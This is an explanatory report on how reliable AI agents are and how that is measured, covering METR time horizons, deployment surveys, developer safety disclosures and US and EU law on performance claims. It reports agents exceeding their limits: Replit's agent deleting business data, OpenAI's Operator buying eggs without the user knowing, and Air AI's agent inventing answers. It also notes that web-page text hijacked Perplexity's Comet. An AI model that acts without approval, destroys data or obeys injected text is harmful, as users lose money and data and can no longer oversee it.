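The last row comes from *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably rose because METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026. The mistake was in the regularisation, which holds fitted values down and can make a curve too flat. That would understate the 80% horizon.

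Zhao (2026) later reanalysed METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and fitted steeper curves for o3 and GPT-5. These imply ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon of 0.27 and 0.29, not far from Ord's 0.32. But on METR's larger 2026 task suite, the slope β was above 1 for only one of 20 models, and for the other 19 the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Ord's rule is a fair first guess, but if anything it overestimates the 80% horizon.

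A difference of a few percentage points in success rate can also move the older 80% horizons by many minutes. All four in the table fall between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people that long were all about equally hard for AI systems, so success hardly changes with task length in that range.

### Whether failures become rarer during a task

Ord has since abandoned the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. Zhao quotes a 2026 statement by Ord that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", and cites fits by Hamilton that also suggest a decline. Hamilton used a curve with an extra shape parameter that equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if it declines. For the best models, the parameter was between 0.6 and 0.9.

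A failure rate that falls as a task goes on helps an agent with very long tasks. For a given 50% horizon, however, it makes high success rates harder to reach, because more of the failures come early.

| Curve, for a 50% horizon of 10 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
| Hamilton's curve, shape 0.9 | 2.8 hours | 5.4 minutes |
| Hamilton's curve, shape 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |
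| METR's logistic curve, with GPT-5's 2025 ratio | 1.8 hours | 2.1 minutes |

Zhao argues that these curves can't show whether failures become rarer as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would barely fall after the first hour because it would already have failed nearly all the hard tasks, even though its failure rate stayed constant within each task. Ord had noted this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

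Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them and found no evidence of falling failure rates in METR's data, and the older data suggested rising failure rates for five leading models. That conclusion assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption with two small open models on an artificial multi-step task and found it false. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to do 96 steps instead of 48, the share of runs still correct after the first 48 fell by 31.5 percentage points. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for about half of the drop.

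These were not agent tasks, so the effect may be larger or smaller for agents. But a good first hour isn't a good reason for a user to stop watching an agent. OpenAI also found more violations when it gave its dots longer sequences of tasks.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

The constant-rate curve and the curve with Hamilton's lower shape parameter give time horizons that differ by a factor of two at an 80% success rate and by a factor of 17 at 99%. A 99% horizon calculated from today's data would therefore depend mostly on which curve the analyst chooses.

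METR writes that measuring a 99% time horizon properly would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. A few faulty tasks would also matter much more than they do at 50%, where they make little difference. If three of METR's 228 tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98.7% and appear to miss the 99% standard.

The roughly 300 error-free trials needed to support a 99% claim would have to be different tasks of the same length, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian report that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended in all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

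### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Developers can train models most easily on such tasks, because the same check can reward success. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer, since an employee who knows the project would often be faster. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR warns that capabilities vary greatly between types of task.

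The November update included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a METR-style estimate with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and the comparison suggests a large gap. The METR-style estimate for the best models at 80% success is 26.7 hours of human work. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google work out at about 12 and 9 minutes, so the estimate is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compared the same models on both sides, the ratios were 33 and 41.

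The 26.7-hour estimate is Naam's extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and not a METR measurement. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the matched comparison would still leave a threefold gap. A high score on the index does not guarantee useful work, since the two models that lead it both fell short in Hong's test of real work.

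### When half the time is enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can be very useful if failures are harmless and easy to spot. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a two-hour task and needs ten minutes to check the result. Half the time the programmer still has to do the work, so they spend an average of 10 + 60 = 70 minutes and save 50. If checking took an hour, they would save nothing. For a proof that a computer can check, even one success in a hundred attempts may be useful.

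Retrying helps less than you would expect from the 50% figure. If attempts were independent, a second try would cut the programmer's average from 70 minutes to 45. But suppose the tasks divide as GPT-5's did, with a third always succeeding, a third always failing and a third succeeding half the time. A second try would then cut the average only to 65 minutes, because most tasks that fail once will fail again.

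None of this helps when an agent makes a purchase, sends a message or deletes a file, because the failed attempt is itself the harm. For those actions, the relevant time horizon is the one at a success rate of 99% or higher, unless a person approves each action first.

### Wording a careful claim

The claim "Our agent can do two hours of work" omits the type of task, the success rate and the level of supervision, all of which a buyer needs. Using METR's 2025 figures, a developer could instead have written that GPT-5, working alone in a test environment, completed about half of self-contained software tasks that take a newly hired engineer 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% of those that take 25 minutes. The developer should also give the number of tasks and the margin of error.

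A shopping agent needs its own evidence, because nobody has shown that time horizons on software tasks carry over to shopping. Its developer might report that the agent correctly placed 2,970 of 3,000 test grocery orders, that each order would take a person five minutes, and that the user approved every payment. If the developer later removes the approval step, the agent still gets 99% of orders right, but the user is now charged for the other 1% without a chance to catch the mistake first.

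## What developers test and disclose before release

The launches and failures described so far come from a few companies, and reporters tend to write about agents that fail. Broader evidence comes from a study of how teams run and test their agents, and from the AI Agent Index, which records what developers publish about theirs.

### Agents at work

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people who build agents, between April and November 2025. They first approached teams they knew at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries and at smaller firms. Fourteen of the 20 teams had an agent in full use and six were running pilots. They recruited survey respondents through a Berkeley conference and online course, an industry meetup and social media, and kept the 86 of 306 responses that described an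 agent in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some results rest on far fewer than 86 answers.

Of the 60 respondents who answered this question, 68% said their agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance of a run without mistakes is 77% over five steps and 36% over 20. A person who checks after five steps also has less to inspect and undo than one who checks after 20.

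Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of their agent's steps in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can choose only how to do each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such a plan, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

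Teams also limit what an agent can access and change. One agent helps engineers diagnose faults in a live system but can't change it, so it writes a bug report and an engineer decides what to do. Another has only the access rights of the employee using it. About half of the surveyed agents (52%) serve the company's own staff, and interviewed teams said they released agents internally first because mistakes there do less harm and experts are available.

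In development, 38% of respondents gave top priority to core technical performance, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Core technical performance includes reliability, robustness and scalability, so fewer respondents may have had reliability alone in mind. Pan and colleagues say that teams get agents into production, despite reliability being the main obstacle, by narrowing the task and keeping a person in the loop. These teams released agents without solving the reliability problem, but gave them less to do than Meta gave Muse or OpenAI gave dots.

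A narrow agent saves less labour, and every check takes somebody's time. Many teams evidently still find the restrictions worthwhile. Some told the researchers that an agent that takes minutes to respond is still ten times as fast as the people who previously did the work.

#### Projects that never reached users

The study covers only agents that had reached users, so it can't show that narrowing a task helps an agent reach them. Suppose 700 of 1,000 agent projects keep to narrow tasks, and one in ten projects reaches users whether its tasks are narrow or not. Then 70% of the agents in use would be narrow, even though narrowing had made no difference.

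The full survey also included research prototypes, which took many more steps than the deployed agents. This may be because teams limit an agent's autonomy before release, or because ambitious projects fail more often. In interviews, teams described limiting autonomy on purpose, which supports the first explanation. To measure the effect, researchers would have to follow projects from the start, including those that teams abandon.

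Company policy also determined who could talk to the researchers, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Teams that are proud of their controls are probably more willing to describe them. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### How teams test

Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human review, 52% had a language model grade the output and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods. With so few responses, the true share using human review could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%, even if the sample were random.

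Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark. They relied on user feedback, monitoring the live product, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. The other five built their own benchmarks, four of them from material they already had, such as support tickets.

The teams had practical reasons for going without such tests. Regulated fields have little public data, and one team's customers each had their own tools and dialogue, so a test written for one customer would not fit another. Feedback can also arrive late. An AI agent's mistake in insurance work may be noticed only after it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. Coding agents are easier to test because a program either passes its tests or fails them.

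All the interviewed teams that used a model as a grader also used human reviewers. Typically, an expert reviews the outputs the grader scores with low confidence, and people check a random sample of the rest. Sampling is more useful for estimating the error rate than for catching errors. Suppose 9,000 outputs a month pass as high-confidence and 1% are wrong. Reviewers who check 5% of these outputs will see 450, including four or five of the 90 errors, and will miss the other 85 or so.

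Much testing is less formal than this. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, describes "vibe checks", in which staff try out a system without a fixed plan before they apply any metrics. Twelve participants did this, and the study describes it as an essential first step. One participant showed colleagues a flawed prototype so they would see the errors and think about how to prevent them. Another turned instinctive reactions to the output into written criteria. Participants often found automated tests of the whole product "bordering on useless".

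Trying a product by hand can reveal common faults quickly, but a few dozen attempts can't rule out rare ones.

A larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, collected 1,340 responses in late 2025. About 52% of respondents said their organisation ran tests on prepared examples, roughly twice the share of teams in Pan's interviews that had a benchmark. LangChain may have defined testing more loosely, and because it sells tools for building and testing agents, its survey probably attracted people who test. Even so, 23% of respondents with agents in production did no evaluation.

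By contrast, 94% of those with agents in production had some way to observe what their agents did. Recording what agents do is therefore more common than testing agents. A record helps a team find the cause of a failure, such as a wrong payment, but does not prevent it. About a third of respondents named quality as the biggest barrier to production, which agrees with the Berkeley-led study.

#### Signs of change in 2026

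Passing a company's own tests has not reliably shown that an agent is ready. In a survey of 157 enterprises reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half had released an agent that passed internal evaluations and then failed. The figure counts companies, not agents, so it doesn't show what share of agents failed. The survey also found that companies were giving agents more autonomy while trusting those evaluations less.

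A month later, companies appeared less willing to let agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of organisations in VentureBeat's August survey of those deploying autonomous agents either allowed some such changes on the basis of automated tests alone or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July.

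Companies seldom rebuild their release procedures in a month, so the 19-point drop probably reflects changed plans or different respondents more than changed practice. Chance may also explain part of it. A drop of that size would be barely statistically significant with 50 respondents in each survey, though clearly significant with 150. If the drop is real, more companies now want a person to approve what an agent does to a live system. That would bring them closer to the habits of the teams interviewed in 2025, but it wouldn't necessarily mean they test their agents any better.

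### What developers publish

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition, examined 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They started from 95 candidates and kept those that met three sets of conditions:

- The agent works with little supervision, pursues broad goals, uses tools to change things outside the conversation and copes with loosely worded requests.
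- It has attracted wide public interest, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to one of several industry safety and transparency groups.
- The public can use it for general purposes without programming skills.

The list includes ChatGPT agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, Perplexity's AI browser Comet, and business products from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce. These conditions select for general-purpose agents, whereas most of the teams Pan interviewed had built agents for one defined process. The products in the Index therefore may not share the short runs and fixed sequences found in that study. Comet, for instance, works on its own after the user makes a request, and the user has little opportunity to intervene.

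The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each of the 30 agents, using public material and correspondence with developers. Eight of the fields concern safety, including protective limits, outside testing and known incidents. Of the 240 safety fields for all the agents, 135 were empty.

| What the developer makes public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward | 18 |
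| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Isolation of the agent from other systems | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented tests by outsiders | 3 |

The four system cards cover ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. More developers publish capability scores for their agents than safety results. According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 of the agents have the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclose agent safety evaluations for only four of those.

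Some developers document only the underlying model. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that this ticks "the AI safety box" while leaving out behaviour that comes from the agent's planning, tools and memory. A model's results can also be a poor guide to how a product performs. The Princeton group found that one model did far better with different software around it. Most developers in the Index did not make the model they use. Almost all the agents outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a fault in a new version of one of these could affect many products at once.

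With business products, the vendor and the customer can each leave testing to the other. HubSpot's Breeze lets a firm build its own agents from templates. Customers can't inspect the model, and they may set tasks that HubSpot didn't foresee. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. A HubSpot customer would therefore have to test its own agent, and LangChain's survey suggests that a sizeable minority of organisations don't test theirs.

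#### Tests that nobody outside can see

A developer may have run tests that it never published. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. They did not test the agents themselves. Before publication, they gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and four offered substantive comments. Developers with good results could have pointed to them then, although companies have many reasons for not replying to researchers.

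The counts in the Index are best read as a measure of what a buyer can check, and they probably understate how much testing developers do. Apple's success rates for the delayed Siri, for example, became public only through a leak, so a researcher relying on Apple's documents would have found no test results.

Disclosure can also make a careful developer look worse than a silent one. Critics could quote the failure rates in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent. They had no comparable figures for Comet, for which researchers found no safety evaluation, outside test or benchmark score, but security researchers showed in 2025 that text on a web page could hijack it. A customer who took the absence of published failures as a sign of safety would wrongly judge Comet the safer product. This gives developers a reason not to publish failures unless their competitors have to publish theirs as well.

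Even a system card may not show users whether an agent is dependable. None of the eight safety fields specifically covers whether the agent gives the same result each time it attempts a task, and OpenAI's cards omit the number of trials behind several important scores.

### What users worry about

Unreliability was the most common concern in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Over one week in December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and sorted their answers. Participants could raise more than one concern. Unreliability came up in 26.7% of the interviews, jobs and the economy in 22.3%, and loss of human autonomy in 21.9%.

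Unreliability was the most frequent concern, but not necessarily the strongest. Many people mentioned it alongside other worries, and concern about jobs better predicted a person's overall view of AI. The sample also consists of active users, so it leaves out people who gave up on AI because it kept getting things wrong. Both this sample and the study of deployed agents are least likely to include the people with the worst experiences.

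In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 37% of participants said unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had seen the problem first-hand. Only 22% said AI helps with decisions. Anthropic compared benefits and harms in five areas, and decision-making was the only one in which more people mentioned the harm than the benefit. Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable output themselves, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real help with decisions.

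Half of the study's participants mentioned saving time, but 18% said the gain was partly an illusion, in some cases because they had to verify the output. One American described a permanent "fact-check tax". Companies that keep a person in the loop pay staff to do this checking, while users of consumer agents have to do it in their own time. The study doesn't show how people feel about agents that buy or delete things, because its examples are mostly about answers, such as invented citations. It also doesn't show that users want such products held back, since the participants kept using AI despite its errors.

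## Legal tests for claims about what an AI product can do

Most developers publish few test results for their agents, so buyers have to take many claims on trust. The law offers some protection, but it treats as separate questions whether a company had evidence for its claim, whether its product was defective, and whether it may sell the product at all. For example, a developer could have evidence for its claim that an agent completes half its tasks, but the agent could still be defective because it deletes a customer's photos.

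### Evidence before the claim

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement by the FTC (1984), a company must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective advertising claim before publishing it. The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the company has grounds for it, and that people would rely on the claim less if they knew the company had none. A company that publishes such a claim without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

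A developer that advertises in January that its agent places 99% of orders correctly, but first tests the agent in March, has broken the rule even if the test confirms the figure. The FTC may consider the March result when it decides whether to bring a case or how strict an order to seek, but the result can't replace a test done before the claim. If the FTC instead charges that the claim was false, evidence from any date counts.

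Advertisers must also support what their ads reasonably imply. A video of an agent booking a restaurant table may imply that the agent usually succeeds, which one successful run can't show. The rule covers only objective claims, not vague boasts. A tester could check whether an agent asks before every purchase, but would struggle to check OpenAI's description of dots as "built to handle everything".

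The amount of evidence a company needs depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and the amount of evidence experts consider reasonable. Two of these factors favour extensive testing for an agent that spends money, because a false claim can be expensive and a few thousand simulated orders cost a software company fairly little.

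The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* also requires the reasonable basis to be "competent and reliable evidence". The FTC's January 2025 order *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* defines this as tests, studies or other evidence based on professional expertise. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known on the subject, so a developer whose agent succeeded once in five attempts can't rely on the success and ignore the failures.

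The definition does not specify a number of trials. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for claims about AI performance are still developing but will probably require information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

The notice requires scientific evidence for claims about a product's health benefits or safety features. Two of the decisions it cites concerned add-on brakes for cars. It is unclear whether this stricter standard would also apply to claims about an agent's safeguards, such as Meta's promise that Muse checks with the user before a purchase.

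The rule requires companies to have evidence for their claims, but not to publish it. The FTC requests the evidence in private investigations, which it rarely announces before they end. A buyer therefore can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing has good evidence or none.

### Three cases against AI companies

#### DoNotPay

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, typically for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It advertised that users could sue anyone at the press of a button. The complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* alleges that the company never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, that employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that the company had hired no lawyers to do so.

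DoNotPay offered a feature to help victims of assault sue in small claims court. According to the complaint, the chatbot asked for a short phrase describing the incident and produced a half-page letter demanding money. DoNotPay also offered to mail such letters to the other side, so a poor letter could be sent and have legal consequences.

The FTC's complaint against DoNotPay gives no error rate for the letters. The FTC did not need one for its main charge, because it could allege that DoNotPay had made the claim without adequate support. The FTC also charged the company with making two false claims, one of which was that its service could find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a business's website using only the owner's email address.

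#### Workado

Workado claimed that its detector could tell AI-generated text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) describes testing in which the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of nonacademic AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the model was trained to classify academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. A developer that tests an agent on office documents but advertises it for shopping would have a similar gap in its evidence.

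An FTC official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The 53% figure alone doesn't show this, because a detector that called every text AI-generated would score 100% on AI-generated text. A buyer also needs to know how often the detector wrongly flags human writing, and the notice doesn't give that rate.

The FTC's final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* requires the company to keep records of its testing, including the test data, the counts of each kind of error, the steps taken to keep training data out of the test, and the reasons why the test suits the product's expected use. Workado must also have current evidence each time it repeats a claim. A similar rule for agents would bar a developer from advertising an old score after a new model had made the agent perform worse.

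An earlier draft would also have required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order still mentions a provision on public statements but doesn't contain one.

#### Air AI

Air AI's claims were the closest to those made for today's agents. It sold a conversational sales agent that it said could hold phone calls of 10 to 40 minutes and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". It also claimed that the agent could do a full-time employee's entire job without training or management.

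The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that the agent often could not place calls, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately, and that some customers never received it. In one alleged case, a customer spent months preparing the agent to answer questions about house plans, but it read private parts of its script aloud, hung up on people and invented answers to questions the script did not cover.

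According to these allegations, the product was sold as capable of complex actions but failed at basic ones. But most of the case concerns promised earnings and refunds, so it does not clearly show how much reliability the law requires. Customers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for the main package, or up to $100,000 for a licence to resell the agent. The FTC estimated that the company took in about $19 million from the alleged deception.

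#### Remedies and present status

| | DoNotPay | Workado | Air AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $193,000 | None | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |
| Main restriction | No claims about its services' performance without adequate evidence | No claims about its detectors' effectiveness without adequate evidence | No selling of business opportunities, and no false claims about any product |
| Status | Final since January 2025, for 20 years | Final since August 2025, for 20 years | Proposed settlement, awaiting a judge's signature when last reported |

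DoNotPay and Workado also had to email customers about the settlements. The FTC agreed to suspend most of Air AI's judgment because the company and its owners could not pay. The $50,000 is less than 0.3% of what customers allegedly lost. On March 24, the FTC (2026) asked the court to approve the settlement, with the defendants' consent. The FTC's case page still listed the case as pending in May.

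DoNotPay and Workado can both continue to sell their products. In each case, two advocacy groups had asked the FTC for further requirements, including independent testing or audits and, for DoNotPay, a warning that its legal advice might be inaccurate. The FTC declined the requests on DoNotPay because the company already had to have evidence before making claims (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, 2025), and it gave a similar answer about Workado. The agency restricted what the companies could say about their products without setting a minimum quality for them.

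DoNotPay and Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court decided how much evidence would have been enough. The orders bind only the companies named in them, though other developers can use them as a guide. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the FTC finalized three more orders in August, over claims about an AI product that supposedly used people's conversations to target advertisements.

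### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

States can also act against misleading claims. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement over allegations that this and similar claims were false or misleading.

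For five years, whenever Pieces uses such a measure in marketing, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated the result. Pieces can instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The company must also tell customers about known limitations and potentially harmful uses.

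An advertised severe error rate of one in 100,000 means little without its unit. Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a day, each containing 40 statements. It can expect a severe error about every 100 days if the rate is per summary, but every two and a half days if it is per statement.

The word "severe" also needs a definition, because a doctor might object to errors that staff at Pieces considered minor. If Pieces classed one hallucination in 100 as severe, a severe rate of one in 100,000 would mean a total rate of one in 1,000. Reviewers who notice only half the errors will report half the true rate. Even with perfect reviewers, Pieces would need about 300,000 independent cases without a severe error to support its figure at 95% confidence.

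General AI models have the same problem. For example, published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra differed widely. A disclosure rule like the one for Pieces would let customers see whether such figures conflict or measure different things.

The settlement doesn't establish that Pieces' figure was wrong. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), the company denied violating the law. It told HIPAA Journal that its stated rate was accurate and that Texas could end the agreement after one year if asked. Pieces may have calculated the rate correctly by its own definition while hospitals understood the claim more broadly. Requiring the definition addresses that problem without first determining the true rate.

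### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

Customers can also lose money when the product itself, rather than an advertisement, gives wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to a grandmother's funeral. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused Moffatt a refund.

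A small claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists what the claimant, Moffatt, had to show: the airline owed him a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was inaccurate, the airline was negligent, Moffatt relied on the statement, and this caused him a loss. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

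In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (reproduced in Low, 2024). The correct policy was elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal did not accept this as a defence because it saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was accurate and another was not.

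The Moffatt v. Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning applies less well to an agent's actions than to a chatbot's answers. Moffatt bought a ticket because of a false statement by the chatbot. When OpenAI's Operator bought eggs, Geoffrey Fowler hadn't relied on any false statement about the order, because he didn't know Operator was placing one. A customer in that position would probably have to argue that the developer broke its contract or designed the agent carelessly. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because a shopping agent's developer is usually separate from the shop, whereas Air Canada both ran the chatbot and sold the ticket.

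#### Mistaken purchases

Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which can let a person cancel a contract made by mistake if an automated system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says companies can't remove this protection with a contract term that makes the consumer solely liable for the system's errors. It recommends confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size.

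This could limit the effect of terms such as Meta's, which make users responsible for what Muse does. But the act was written before today's agents existed, and it refers to a person's own error when dealing with someone else's automated system. That clearly covers a shopper who types 11 when they want one, but it is less clear that it covers a shopper whose own agent ignores a correct instruction.

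#### A 2026 ruling on who acted

In August 2026, a US appeals court considered a case in which Amazon had sued Perplexity because the agent in its Comet browser entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that a judge ordered Perplexity in March to stop, but that the order did not take effect during Perplexity's appeal.

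The appeals court reversed the order, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". It held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, partly because Comet sent information from the screen through the user's own device.

This ruling gives a developer little support when a customer complains about an unwanted purchase. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court addressed only the hacking laws and left other claims open, including breach of contract. A ruling that the user entered an account doesn't settle who should pay if the agent then buys the wrong thing. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) also warns that the result depended on how Comet worked. Dots and Muse run in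 their developers' clouds, so a court might rule differently on them.

Both decisions attribute the software's actions to a person or company rather than to the software itself. The Canadian tribunal held the company responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, and the US court treated the user as the one who entered the account.

### European duties on accuracy and defects

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a standard for the product itself. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by adding backups.

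These duties cover several of the qualities the Princeton group measured, including consistency and robustness. But the Act sets no minimum score, because the appropriate level depends on what the system is for and what is technically possible. A developer must also declare the system's accuracy figure to customers, whereas an American company can usually keep its evidence private.

The EU has postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants and assessing credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that buys groceries and answers email would not normally be high-risk, but it probably would be if its developer sold it for screening job applicants.

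#### Which harms count as damage

The revised Product Liability Directive covers more software than the old one, but only some of the harm that agents cause. It expressly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but must generally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A court can presume a defect if the developer refuses to obey a court order to disclose evidence.

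The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. The effect on agents is uneven:

| Agent's mistake | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Deletes family photos that nobody can restore | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
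| Buys a non-refundable ticket without permission | No, because the loss is only financial |
| Gives a seller's address to a stranger | Not unless it leads to a covered harm, such as an injury |

The directive would therefore not cover two of the best-known failures, Replit's agent deleting business data and Operator spending a user's money, even if they happened in Europe after the new rules took effect. Customers might still have a claim under contract law or other national rules.

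### What the rules decide for a consumer agent

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have evidence for its claim? | It needs a reasonable basis before making the claim | Consumer law bans misleading claims, and authorities can demand proof |
| Was the agent defective? | State law decides, and courts disagree about whether software is a product | The new directive decides, but only for certain kinds of harm |
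| May the developer sell it? | Yes, with no general minimum success rate | Yes, with no general minimum success rate unless its use is high-risk |

For a general consumer agent, only the question about evidence has a reasonably clear answer, and that answer depends on what the developer claims. A developer can satisfy the US rule by improving its agent or by promising less. The rule would have allowed Apple to sell an early, unreliable Siri if Apple had described it accurately. The lawsuit over the iPhone advertisements ended without a finding on whether Apple had described Siri accurately.

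The rule could apply to OpenAI's statement that it had trained ChatGPT agent to "actively refuse" bank transfers. The 89% refusal rate in OpenAI's own test contradicted the statement if reasonable users took it to mean that the agent would always refuse, but the evidence supported it if they took it as a description of the training. No regulator is known to have brought such a case.

#### Whether a warning is enough

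A warning that an agent makes mistakes can help a developer if it changes what customers understand the claim to mean. For example, OpenAI had evidence for the claim "refuses about nine in ten bank transfers in our tests", which is different from "refuses bank transfers". A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" helps much less, because it leaves out which safeguard fails and how often. Under US advertising law, a warning in small print might not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

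Warnings have less effect on whether a product is defective. Under the EU directive, a warning can't make an otherwise unsafe product safe, and a developer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. A warning also can't replace the accuracy that the AI Act will require of high-risk systems.

A confirmation step can help a developer more than a warning. Under US law on electronic transactions, a company that lets customers check and correct an order before paying is less likely to have the contract cancelled. The company still needs evidence that the step works. If it advertises that its agent always asks before paying, it needs tests of how often the agent pays without asking.
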